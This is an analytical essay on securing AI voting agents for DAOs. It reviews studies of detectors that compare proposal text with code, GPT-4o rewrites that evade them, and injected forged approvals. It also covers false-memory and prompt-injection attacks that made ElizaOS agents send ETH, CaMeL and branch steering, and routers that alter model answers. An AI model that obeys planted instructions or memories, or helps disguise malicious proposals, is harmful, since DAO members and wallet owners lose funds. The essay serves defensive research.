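With r at 98.3% and f at 6.6%, 1,000 proposals would give these results:

| Share mismatched | Mismatches caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
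| 23.1%, as in the test | 227 | 51 | 82% |
| 5% | 49 | 63 | 44% |
| 1% | 10 | 66 | 13% |

The detector is equally good in each row. When nearly all proposals are honest, even if it wrongly flags only a small share of them, the false warnings outnumber the correct ones.

A precision of 13% may still be tolerable. A delegate who sees 50 proposals a year would investigate about three false alarms, which is little work compared with losing a treasury. Cai and colleagues intend the system to flag proposals for a person to review. Making an agent vote Against on every warning would be a mistake, because it would then oppose about three honest proposals a year.

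The rate of mismatches depends on how much detail a description has to give. Ma and colleagues found that only 34% of the proposals they checked described the code's actions at all, and that fewer than 30% of those did so completely. If a description must be complete, about nine in ten proposals fall short. Most of their authors are probably careless or busy. Ao, Liu and Zhang's *AgentDAO* (2025) instead presents a system that writes the payload from a plain-language request and simulates the result.

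### How many were thefts?

Cai and colleagues scanned the 10,190 executed proposals, flagged 671 and confirmed 544 of those as mismatched. They classed 69 of the mismatched proposals as malicious and 475 as irresponsible, meaning that the description was inadequate but no exploit followed. By their labels, about one in ten flagged proposals was malicious.

The totals are hard to reconcile. A detector with 98.3% recall should have found about 878 mismatches in the Tally set alone, yet the larger scan produced only 671 flags. The researchers also divide the 893 labelled mismatches into groups of 69 and 475, which leaves 349 in neither group. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the accuracy figures are best read as results for the labelled set.

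Some of the 69 may not be attacks either. Two are sales of locked voting tokens by Fei DAO, in which the researchers treat a call to `changeProxyAdmin` as a hidden takeover. Tally's *TIP-121c* (2022) describes one sale, of 112,000 veBAL to Aave Companies for 1 million DAI, a dollar-pegged token. According to the description, a multisig will release the DAI for holders of the DAO's TRIBE token after Aave confirms that it can use "the veBAL-holding smart contracts". Holders can't transfer veBAL like an ordinary token, so handing over control of those contracts looks like the way to deliver it. Cai and colleagues report that the projects confirmed nine cases as malicious, including the other Fei sale, but the published text of this one supports an innocent reading.

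Similar doubts apply to two more of their examples. Proposals at Flux and Ondo were described as decentralising price feeds and called `acceptOwnership`. In the usual design, the account that calls this function receives control, so the DAO would have been gaining control of the contracts. At Kroma, proposals described a change of address for a Security Council member but also destroyed and created membership tokens, which may be how the council moves a membership to a new address.

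Other cases are plainly thefts or attempts at theft. A proposal at Aggregated Finance had only the letter "a" as its description, and its payload transferred 90 ETH. A proposal at Loot DAO would have taken 477 ETH. Cai and colleagues include it among nine previously unreported cases, but the security firm BlockSec had posted a public alert about it on 5 January 2024, and members voted the proposal down five days later.

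A voting agent faces the same ambiguity as the people who labelled these proposals. Comparing the trace with the text can show that a proposal changes a contract's administrator without mentioning it. To tell a sale from a takeover, the agent has to know who the new administrator is and what the DAO agreed to sell. It could ask the proposer for a clearer description before voting ends.

### Descriptions written to pass the check

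An attacker who knows how the detector works can word a description to try to evade it. Cai and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o rewrite 84 malicious descriptions without changing what the code did. Gray-box attackers knew the detector's method but not its exact instructions, while white-box attackers knew both. The detector stopped about 80% of gray-box attacks and about 70% of white-box attacks.

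These rates probably overstate how well the guard works. The researchers counted an attack as stopped if the guard flagged it, but also if the guard missed it and the rewritten proposal still revealed the dangerous recipient or amount to a separate model playing the voter. An agent that relied on the guard alone would have let those missed attacks through. Cai and colleagues consider gray-box access realistic for an attacker who has read their paper, but the paper prints the guard's instructions and its list of dangerous functions, so an operator who copies the published version should expect white-box attacks.

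Attackers can also try again. If each gray-box attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

This gives 49% for three attempts, 67% for five and 89% for ten.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because they share a payload. Suppose one payload in five is easy to disguise and the rest are impossible to disguise. The average success rate is still 20%, but ten attempts with the same payload are no more likely to succeed than one. Learning from failures would make later attempts more likely to succeed, although in the experiment the defence stayed roughly as effective over four rounds of attack.

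A proposer needs enough voting power to submit a proposal publicly, and failed proposals make members suspicious. Testing drafts privately on a copy of the guard avoids these failed public attempts. The deployed guard runs the model five times and takes the majority answer, which costs about $0.08 a proposal with GPT-4o. Testing ten drafts would therefore cost less than a dollar, and the DAO would see only the draft that passed.

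Cai and colleagues tried to strengthen the guard by having another model write new rules after each round. On unseen proposals, the revised guard stopped 66.7% of white-box attacks, while the original stopped 77.8%. The attacker and the guard both ran on GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't show how well the guard would work against an attacker using a more capable model.

The description can also carry a prompt injection, since the checking model has to read it. The researchers added four kinds of instruction to malicious descriptions, including a forged approval from a security council. Without protection, the most effective kind made the model call the proposal consistent in 60% of cases. When the researchers marked where the description began and ended and told the model to treat everything in between as data, the success rate fell to 4%, a single case.

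If one case is 4% of the sample, the sample was about 25, which is too small to rule out a true rate near 20%. The instructions were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could adapt them to the new boundaries. The test covered only instructions in the description, while experiments on hijacking whole agents have also planted instructions in the agents' memory.

### Proposals that pass and are still bad

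A proposal's text can match its code even when the proposal should be rejected. If the text offers 90 ETH to the proposer's friend for a report nobody needs, and the payload sends that friend 90 ETH, the text supports every action, but the agent still has to judge the spending. A clean result may mislead the agent if the operator presents the check as a sign of safety, so the model should receive a list of actions and supporting passages, without a general verdict such as "passed".

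An accurate description of a proposal's code doesn't help much against an attacker who already has the votes to pass it. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) studied 48 DAOs in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* and found attacks that exploit the design of governance even when the code has no bugs. In one attack that BlockSec reconstructed, the attacker held about 91% of the voting power and was the only voter.

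The check also needs time to run and someone who can act on its warning. At Token of Power, which had no timelock, an attacker proposed, approved and executed a theft of about $1.58 million in a single block, according to Bitcoinist. Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, found in April 2026 that it had no way to veto a malicious proposal after a vote. MathildaDV.eth (2026), in *[SECURITY] Emergency Governance*, proposed temporarily giving a multisig control of execution. At ENS, by contrast, an agent that found a mismatch after voting could still alert the Security Council.

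Signalling votes, including most Snapshot polls, have no payload to simulate, so the system would not help the tutorial agent with an ENS social proposal. If a multisig later carries out the result, its signers can compare that transaction with what members approved. They should check it without relying on the website that asks them to sign, because a compromised interface can display a different transaction from the one they are signing.

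## Planted instructions and false memories in agents with wallets

An attacker can try to influence an agent's vote without putting anything in the proposal. Many agents keep a record of earlier conversations and reread it before they act, so text planted in one conversation can change what the agent does in another. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, demonstrated this on agents that could send cryptocurrency.

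### How ElizaOS connects a model to a wallet

The agents ran on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building bots that chat on social media and use blockchains. In early 2025, bots built with it managed more than $25 million. Four parts of an ElizaOS agent matter here:

- Clients connect the agent to platforms such as Discord and X.
- A character file sets which model the agent uses and how it should behave.
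- A database stores its conversations from every platform.
- Plugins carry out actions. The Ethereum plugin holds the wallet's private key and sends transactions.

Patlan and colleagues describe everything the model receives at a given moment as a context:

c = (p, d, k, h)

Here p is the user's request, d is outside data such as web pages, k is fixed knowledge and h is the stored history. Warnings about prompt injection usually concern d, but an attack can also come through h, because much of the history was originally other people's messages or web pages.

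The private key appears in none of the four, so the model never receives it and no message can trick the model into revealing it. However, the model's output determines when the plugin is called and which recipient it uses. An attacker who changes that output gets a valid signature without the key leaving the plugin. A voting agent's signing tool has the same weakness.

ElizaOS does have a check between the model's plan and the transaction. According to *SoK: Security and Privacy of AI Agents for Blockchain* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), the check calculates a risk score from a token's performance and market conditions, and blocks transactions that score too badly. This might stop an agent from buying a worthless token, but it wouldn't stop the agent from sending ordinary ETH to a thief, because there is nothing wrong with the token.

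### From a reply on X to a false memory

Patlan and colleagues first gave an agent an X account and a wallet on Sepolia, a test network whose coins have no value. They replied to one of its posts with a request for 0.001 ETH, and the agent sent it. They repeated the test on Ethereum's main network, and the agent sent real money.

They then marked replies as data and told the model not to follow instructions inside them. This stopped the attack until the bot's owner made a genuine transfer through another channel. The record of that transfer went into the shared history, so a stranger's request now resembled something the agent had properly done before. Under those conditions, every prompt-based defence they tried on X failed.

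An attacker can also plant false records in an agent's memory. On Discord, the researchers sent a message that contained a made-up exchange about transfers and ended with a question about flowers. The agent answered the question, and ElizaOS stored the whole message. When a user on X later asked the agent to send ETH, it sent the money to the attacker's address. The user's request was genuine, so a filter checking only the conversation on X would have found nothing suspicious.

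That transfer took place on Sepolia. In a separate experiment, the researchers wrote a false instruction directly into the database of an agent on Cosmos, another blockchain system, and the agent redirected a transfer on a test network. The evidence for false memories therefore comes from test networks, while the evidence for the simple request on X comes from a live network. This difference gives operators little reassurance, because the agent had already sent real money as readily as test coins.

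These attacks make memory a trust boundary. A stranger's message is untrusted when it arrives, but it gains authority without any check if the software stores it with no record of the sender and later presents it to the model as the agent's own history.

A voting agent can avoid much of this risk because it needs little memory. The operator can keep the mandate in a file that nobody else can edit. The agent can look up its past votes on Snapshot or in the Governor, where a forum user can't alter them. It may still need to remember facts such as whether a team delivered its last project, and those records should include their source.

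### What CrAIBench measured in 2025

Patlan and colleagues also built CrAIBench, a set of simulated blockchain tasks. It extends AgentDojo, a widely used test in which agents do everyday work with tools and some of the material they read contains hostile text. CrAIBench's main part has 135 tasks and 564 attack cases, divided among basic transactions, trading, and tasks that combine DAOs with NFTs (unique digital tokens). In one governance task, the user asks the agent to change a vote to Abstain, but the planted text contains an instruction to support another proposal first and a claim that the user has already approved this.

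The researchers placed the same core text either in data returned by a tool or in a summary of the agent's past actions. They tried three sets of instructions. The basic set had no specific warning, the secure set warned about suspicious memories and tool results, and the confirmation set required the user's approval before any blockchain transaction. All three marked outside text as data. The attacks succeeded at these rates in the DAO and NFT tasks:

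| Model | Tool result, basic | Tool result, secure | False memory, basic | False memory, secure | False memory, confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.5% | 59.7% | 84.7% | 85.5% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o | 68.5% | 40.5% | 87.1% | 78.2% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 70.2% | 15.3% | 77.4% | 64.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 5.6% | 4.8% | 78.2% | 31.5% | 59.7% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 followed almost none of the instructions planted in tool results, but with basic instructions it acted on 78% of the false memories. A rule requiring confirmation protected it less than a general warning did. One likely reason is that a rule in the prompt is only more text for the model to weigh, and an attacker can plant a false memory that the user has already confirmed. The rule also reduced the number of ordinary tasks GPT-4o completed in this group, from all 32 with the basic instructions to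 12.

Message labels may explain part of the gap between tool results and memories. In a transcript that the researchers published, the summary of past actions reaches the model in a message labelled as the user's, and developers train models to give users' messages more weight than tool results. An operator can at least avoid putting retrieved history under the user's label.

The researchers had more success when they fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with added memory attacks and 3,000 ordinary requests. After training, 2 of 121 false-memory attacks succeeded (1.7%), down from 103 (85.1%). But the test used single-step tasks and the same kind of attack the model had trained on, and nobody then adapted the attack to the trained model.

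### How models of 2026 respond to false memories

All of these models are now old, and their scores are best read as history. A close comparison for newer ones comes from Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, who tested the whole path of an attack. They measured whether a hostile document made an assistant store a false memory, whether a later conversation retrieved it and whether the assistant then acted on it. The tasks and attacks differ from CrAIBench's, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. These are the results for memories intended to change an agent's actions:

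| Model | Stored the false memory | Acted on it in a related task | Acted on it in an unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 89% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 80% | 11% |

The last two columns count only cases where the false memory was already in the model's context. With all three stages combined, between 3% and 66% of attacks succeeded in related tasks, depending on the model.

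Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored a false memory, but in related tasks it acted on 60% of the false memories it was given. Its protection worked mostly when memories were being written, so an attacker with access to the database, as in the Cosmos experiment, would bypass it. The surrounding software also mattered, as GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a memory system like Claude's or Gemini's.

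Some memory systems do little to check what they save. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), agents stored planted text in 98% of cases on average. The only two systems with lower rates rewrote content before saving it, which sometimes removed the attack by accident.

*Bad Memory* (2026) found that planted memories never made GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus give away credentials in ten trials each, but nearly all the models tested made unauthorised tool calls to install particular versions of software packages. The stronger models seem to detect requests that look like theft but not those that look like routine work. Voting is routine work for a voting agent, so a planted instruction to cast a particular vote may go undetected.

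### Training and warning the model

Operators can try to make the model more resistant with warnings in the prompt, markers around outside text or further training. They can also add a filter that removes suspicious text before the model reads it. These defences are easy to add to an existing agent, but they often work less well against an attacker who keeps trying than against a fixed set of attacks.

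Pulipaka and colleagues used an automatic method to improve their warnings about memory, after which Kimi K2.6 stored 2.5% of the false memories meant to change its actions. When they adapted the attack to the warnings, the figure rose to 37.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at zero in both tests, so the protection varied by model.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences in a similar way. One filter, PIGuard, blocked every attack in the fixed set when it protected GPT-4o-mini. Another model then rewrote the attacks over six rounds, with feedback only on which ones had worked, and the success rate rose from zero to 28.0%.

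AutoDojo also shows why voting is hard to protect. Without any defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the user let outside text decide what to do, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two groups of more precise requests. A filter looks for text that resembles an instruction, but if the user has already asked the agent to act on a document, the attacker can write ordinary-looking content instead. An operator who tells an agent to read the debate and vote as it thinks best leaves much of the decision to that text.

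### Fixing the plan before reading the proposal

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025, doesn't rely on the model to recognise an attack. It limits what an attack can change, and works as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It sees no outside text.
2. It writes a short program that sets out every step the agent may take.
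3. An interpreter runs the program. When a step requires someone to read untrusted text, a second, quarantined model reads it and returns a value. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the values against security policies, for example that private data may go only to people with permission to read it.

For a vote, the program could be very short:

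```python
proposal = governor.get_proposal(PROPOSAL_ID)
debate = forum.get_posts(PROPOSAL_ID)
answer = quarantined_model(MANDATE, proposal, debate,
                           allowed=["For", "Against", "No vote"])
if answer != "No vote":
    cast_vote(ACCOUNT, PROPOSAL_ID, answer)
```

The names in capitals stand for values that the operator supplied. If a forum post tells the agent to transfer its tokens, nothing happens, because the program has no step that transfers tokens. The post can still affect the value of `answer`:

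| Part of the vote | Permitted source | What hostile text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The fixed program | Nothing |
| Account | The operator's settings | Nothing |
| Proposal | The operator's settings or the Governor's records | Nothing |
| Choice | The quarantined model's answer | Any of the allowed answers |

An agent that finds new proposals by itself needs a policy for the third row that accepts identifiers from the Governor's list of open proposals and rejects those found in forum posts. Both are outside data, so the policy depends on the interpreter's record of where each identifier came from.

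### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) discuss the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original AgentDojo evaluation. In one, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and the automatic scoring counted the attacker's words in the quotation as a success. In the other, the user had asked the agent to follow a document's payment instructions, and the attacker had changed the document. CaMeL's designers exclude this second case from the threats it is meant to stop. Garby and colleagues found that the same kinds of attack remain in other systems, and they regard this as a limit of the whole approach. Voting on a proposal resembles the payment case, because the operator wants the agent to act on what the proposal contains.

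CaMeL blocks the other attacks, but agents using it complete fewer ordinary tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 AgentDojo attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own design, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. Ma, Li and colleagues also found CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences, but it caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of five models.

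In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the agent discovered it needed an extra step when the program could no longer be changed.

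A voting agent should lose much less than that because it takes the same few steps every time. A developer can write the program by hand and leave out the planning model, much as human.tech did in its ENS tutorial.

The program has to be narrow, though. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policies on a task that asked it to follow the instructions in a file exactly. The planning model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool, so whoever wrote the file again controlled what the agent did. An operator who asks an agent to "do whatever the forum decided" could get the same kind of program.

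Agents also have to keep the record of sources when they pass text to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents that each used CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first agent read the database and the second wrote a summary, and neither followed the instruction. But the second agent put the summary inside its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. A DAO could make the same mistake if its research agent sent a forum summary to a voting agent as part of the instructions.

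Their remedy gives each request separate fields for instructions and outside data, and the interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering the instruction field. Across five models, attacks on their multi-agent benchmark succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent used it separately and in none with the two fields. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that this doesn't show immunity, because the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks. Memory needs the same treatment, since an agent that stores text and reads it later is in effect sending a message to itself.

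Even within one agent, Garby and colleagues point out, CaMeL's interpreter may label a value as trusted when untrusted text determined it. For example, the program might set the choice to "For" if the quarantined model approves and to "Against" if it doesn't. Both words come from the trusted program, but the proposal's text determines which one the agent uses. A policy that relied on the label would wrongly treat the choice as the operator's.

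### The choice still depends on the text

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls the remaining problem branch steering. An attacker can't add a step to the plan, but can mislead the quarantined model into sending the program down a path the attacker prefers. The paper's examples involve agents that operate a web browser. A voting program's main paths are For and Against, so an attacker needs only branch steering to change the vote.

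*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a system that sets in advance what each path may do, such as which web requests it may send. The system blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks. These limits are less useful for a ballot, because a voting agent must be free to vote either way.

A stricter property would rule out steering altogether. Garby and colleagues define one under which, leaving aside runs that never finish, changes to untrusted text have no effect on the probabilities of the agent's actions. In simplified form:

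P(action | mandate, text₁) = P(action | mandate, text₂)

An agent whose vote did not depend on the proposal's text would be immune to injection, but it would also be useless, because it would vote the same way on every proposal, however good or bad.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studied how much a single hostile text can sway a model's judgement in group deliberation. The data came from a British experiment in which small groups wrote opinions on policy questions and a language model summarised them in a consensus statement. Gudiño-Rosero replaced one opinion with a planted text and checked whether the statement changed sides. The tests covered 62 questions and seven models, most of them small.

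Planted texts in favour of a policy turned 79.2% of undecided statements and 58% of opposing ones into agreement. Texts against a policy turned 49.2% of undecided statements and 35.3% of supportive ones into opposition. Direct orders to the model worked better than emotional appeals or false statistics. If voting agents behave similarly, the most exposed proposals would be the contested ones, where a delegate's votes are also most likely to decide the result. Agents would also be easier to push towards For than Against, and somebody trying to take a DAO's money needs For votes.

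Gudiño-Rosero then added three defences to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and measured how often statements still changed:

| Defence | Statements that changed |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector deletes planted texts | 47.7% |
| The model also receives each opinion as a stance with short reasons | 41.6% |
| Training also teaches the model to count the stances and follow the majority | 20.2% |

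In the second row, the detector had removed 99.3% of the planted texts, so injection can't explain most of the remaining changes. More likely, the small model often misjudged the majority even from honest opinions, which also makes the 57.9% a poor measure of how many attacks worked. Even without an attack, the full defence altered about 15% of statements.

The largest improvement came from giving the model a rule for turning opinions into a result. A grant proposal has no majority to count, but an operator can still turn part of the mandate into rules. For example, the agent might vote For only if the grant costs less than $50,000, the proposal gives dates for its milestones and the team has reported on its previous grant. Ordinary code can read the amount from the payload. The quarantined model can check the other two conditions and quote a passage for each, and code can then work out the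 vote.

An order to vote For would have much less effect on such an agent, because no model chooses the vote directly. The attacker would have to make the model misread a milestone or accept a false report, so it is still worth training the quarantined model to resist manipulation, even though the fixed program keeps it away from the wallet. The agent should also get the team's reports from a source that the applicant can't edit.

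## Getting the model's answer unaltered: API routers and Cybergov's published runs

Even an agent that follows a fixed program usually depends on another company for its model's answers, because few operators run a large model themselves. The rest send each request to an API, the interface through which a company sells access to its model. Many do so through a router, a service that forwards each request to the company that runs the requested model. A router lets customers use different companies' models through one account. Some routers are also cheaper than the official API, or work in regions where it isn't available.

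A router can read and change everything that passes through it. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which decrypts the request and opens a second connection to the model's provider. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no provider cryptographically ties the answer its model produces to the answer the customer receives. Routers also buy access from one another. The customer chooses only the first router in the chain, but every router in it can read and change the traffic.

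For a voting agent, the request contains the mandate, the proposal and the debate, and the response contains the vote. A router could delete a paragraph from the proposal, so that even a sound model would judge an altered text. It could also change the vote in the response.

### Tests on 428 routers

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify stores, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley (2026) describes the procedure in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. The researchers ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment, executed every command the router returned, and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They also let the routers see planted credentials, including keys to Amazon's cloud service and the private key of an Ethereum account.

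| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Exposed a planted cloud credential that somebody then used | 0 | 17 |
| Exposed a planted Ethereum key whose account somebody then emptied | 0 | 1 |

The Ethereum account held less than $50, but the thief only needed to see its key in passing traffic. A voting agent avoids this kind of theft if its key never appears in a request.

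The sample represents the cheap end of the market. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, two open-source templates account for most of the free ones, and the study left out enterprise services. Nine routers, or 2.1% of the sample, were malicious, but the risk for an operator's own router may be higher or lower. The figure for paid routers is especially uncertain. Even if the 28 were a random sample, finding one malicious router among them would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 18%.

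The tests could also miss routers that alter responses only some of the time. One of the nine changed nothing until it had handled 50 requests. If a voting agent sent one request per proposal and saw 50 proposals a year, that router would leave its answers unaltered for a year. Another altered responses only for certain programming projects whose agents ran commands without asking. The researchers used coding tasks and counted only malicious commands and software packages, so they would not have detected a router that altered votes.

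An honest router can expose its customers too. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured routers as decoys, and other people built these into their own services. Traffic from 440 coding sessions passed through the decoys and contained 99 credentials. Of those sessions, 401 were running commands without a person's approval. The users had no way to know that their traffic was passing through the decoys.

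### One digit on the way to the signer

Suppose an agent with 150,000 delegated votes asks a model about a grant in a DAO that uses the Governor contract. The model decides against the grant, and a dishonest router changes one digit:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Model | Returns a tool call to vote 0, Against |
| Router | Changes the 0 to 1, For |
| Policy check | Finds an open proposal, a permitted function and a valid choice, and accepts |
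| Signer | Signs a vote of 1 |
| Governor | Verifies the signature and counts 150,000 votes For |

The model answered correctly, nobody stole the key and the signature is valid, but the router altered the answer before it reached the agent. Comparing the recorded vote with the model's answer would have caught the parsing error in the ENS tutorial, but it doesn't help here because the agent has only the altered answer. The router can also rewrite the model's written reason to match.

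CaMeL's separation of planning from reading doesn't close this gap either. The quarantined model may return "Against", but if that answer passes through a router, the fixed program may receive "For".

### Checks the agent's operator can add

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that need no help from the provider. They used synthetic samples, so the results show how the defences handle known kinds of tampering but are weak evidence of how often they would work in real use.

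The policy gate refuses by default, blocking commands that download from unapproved websites or install unapproved packages. It stopped all 1,000 malicious samples and wrongly blocked 1.0% of ordinary commands. An attacker who knew about the gate and used an approved website got past it every time.

Anomaly screening looks for unusual features in a tool call. It flagged 89.0% of plain code injections but only about half of the attacks designed to evade detection, and it raised false alarms on 6.7% of ordinary calls. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, it flagged 43.5% of the plain injections.

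The append-only log records each request and response in an entry of about 1.26 kilobytes that nobody can later edit. It helps an operator work out afterwards which sessions a bad router handled, but it does not prevent attacks.

These defences suit agents that run commands better than agents that vote. A gate can ban an unknown website but not a vote of "For" or "Against", and a changed digit has no unusual features for a screen to detect. The log would contain the altered vote and nothing to compare it with. Replacing "For" and "Against" with random code words wouldn't hide the vote from the router, which can read the request that defines them.

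Connecting directly to the provider removes the router. An operator who can't do that can send the same question by two independent routes and sign only if the answers agree. One dishonest router could then block a vote but couldn't decide how the agent votes. The second request costs little for an agent that votes about once a week.

### Whether the requested model answered

A router can also send the request to a different model. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 routers selling GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. It used factual questions that the advertised model answers correctly and cheaper models tend to miss, and compared each router's accuracy with the official API's.

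Seven of the ten cheaper routers differed from the official API on at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap that large would still appear about 7% of the time. Using a different model could lower accuracy, but so could changing the instructions or settings, or returning stored answers. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, the verdict changed for seven of 35 combinations of router and model, so a router that passes once may fail before the next vote.

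For identical requests, five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text) than the official API. The lower figure is roughly 3,000 words, enough for a long set of hidden instructions. The extra tokens could also come from an accounting difference or an inflated bill, and a customer can't tell which. Four routers returned tool calls when the request had disabled tools, so an agent's own software should refuse calls to any tool it hasn't enabled.

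Wu and colleagues found no malicious code in 3,332 responses. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, because they tested different routers and sent simple requests that carried no credentials.

Reputable routers also change requests. OpenRouter is widely used, and its *router metadata* documentation describes a record of failed attempts, fallbacks to other providers or models, and any plugin that materially altered the request or response. One such plugin compresses long inputs. A voting agent should refuse an answer based on a compressed proposal, for the same reason it shouldn't cut proposals at 3,000 characters.

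### How Cybergov turns three answers into one vote

Cybergov, an AI voter on the Polkadot blockchain, publishes its model runs so that outsiders can check them. Its developer is Karim Jedda, who posts on Polkadot's forum as Karim. Karim, in *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*, set out the plan when he applied for votes from the Web3 Foundation, which lends voting power to selected delegates. *Cybergov V0*, his 2025 account of the finished system, describes the following steps:

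1. Every hour, a program checks for new proposals on Polkadot, its sister network Kusama and a test network called Paseo.
2. It copies the proposal's text from Subsquare, a governance website. A language model with neutral instructions answers simple questions about the text, and the program saves a cleaned version.
3. A public job on GitHub's servers loads the voting code and the cleaned text.
4. Three models, named Balthazar, Caspar and Melchior, each choose Aye, Nay or Abstain and give reasons.
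5. A program on Karim's own server submits the combined vote to the blockchain and posts the reasons as a comment.

Under Karim's plan, Cybergov votes Aye or Nay only if at least two models agree, and otherwise abstains. It doesn't read linked documents, which somebody could change later, and abstains when a proposal relies heavily on them. That makes the input easier to check but leaves out useful evidence. A forum member pointed out that the links often contain the budget and milestones.

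Karim expected three models to be more accurate than one. If each model is right with probability p, their errors are independent and nobody abstains, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This comes to 64.8% when p is 60%, a modest gain, but only 35.2% when p is 40%, which is worse than a single model. The errors are unlikely to be independent anyway, because all three models read the same cleaned text. If the earlier model misreports the budget, all three may receive the wrong figure.

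The majority rule also gives little protection against a router that alters answers, because if one router carries all three, it can change two as easily as one. Karim planned to reach the models through OpenRouter, but he doesn't say in his later account whether he did.

### The signing account and the voting record

The key to the account that receives delegated votes is on a device with no network connection. For everyday voting, Karim uses proxies, which are accounts that Polkadot allows to act on behalf of the main one. *Cybergov V0* describes them as having "Governance delegation from the main account", so they appear to be restricted to governance. A thief who took a proxy's key could misuse the votes but should not be able to transfer the main account's tokens. However, governance can cover more than voting, and *Cybergov V0* doesn't list the calls that the permission allows.

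The voting program loads the proxy's key on Karim's server, not on GitHub, so someone who tampered with the public job could change a vote but wouldn't obtain the key.

Karim published both accounts around the start of Cybergov's term, so neither contains a voting record. Polkassembly, another governance website, has a record of one of Cybergov's votes on Polkadot. A proposer had made a mistake and posted a notice directing voters to the correct proposal. All three models abstained because there was nothing to assess, while another voter voted Nay "as requested by the proposer". Abstaining did no obvious harm, but the models treated the notice as an empty funding request when the proposer wanted people to reject it.

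There is no sign that Cybergov still votes, but its present status is unclear. Subsquare's *Decentralized Voices* page shows that Cybergov's group of 12 delegates served from 1 September 2025 to 15 January 2026, and it lists no later group. It lists the foundation's delegation as 2 million DOT, Polkadot's token. A mid-2026 copy of the Polkadot Forum shows no activity in the Cybergov thread since 10 September 2025. Cybergov's code is free for anyone to run.

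### What Cybergov's files can show

For each vote, Cybergov publishes the inputs, the models' outputs and a file called a manifest. The manifest contains the hashes of the inputs and outputs and identifies the version of the code. Cybergov then hashes the manifest itself:

h = H(manifest)

GitHub's public log displays h, and the voting program puts h on the blockchain in the same transaction as the vote. If Karim later edited a published file, its hash would no longer match. A reader might use these records to support four separate claims:

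| Claim | Cybergov's evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This input was used | The manifest contains the input's hash, and GitHub logged the run | The text may differ from the real proposal, or a router may have changed it after it left GitHub |
| This model and version answered | The published code names the model it requests | The service may have used another model or version |
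| This output was returned | The manifest contains the output's hash | A router may have changed the answer before GitHub received it |
| This output was signed | One signed transaction contains both the vote and h | The vote may not match the output, which anyone can check while the files are available |

The evidence is strongest for the signature. It is weak for the model's identity, because neither GitHub nor Karim can see which model a remote service runs.

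*Cybergov V0* acknowledges that Karim could forge the inputs, and argues that others would notice. They could detect a false budget by comparing the published input with the original proposal, but it would be harder to detect an operator selecting for a convenient answer. GitHub numbers its public runs, so repeating one until it gives that answer leaves a trace. But an operator could privately test several honest-looking versions of the cleaned text, then use the most favourable one for a single public run. Karim planned to set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their answers, at or near zero. This makes a run easier for auditors to repeat, but it also makes private tests better at predicting the public result.

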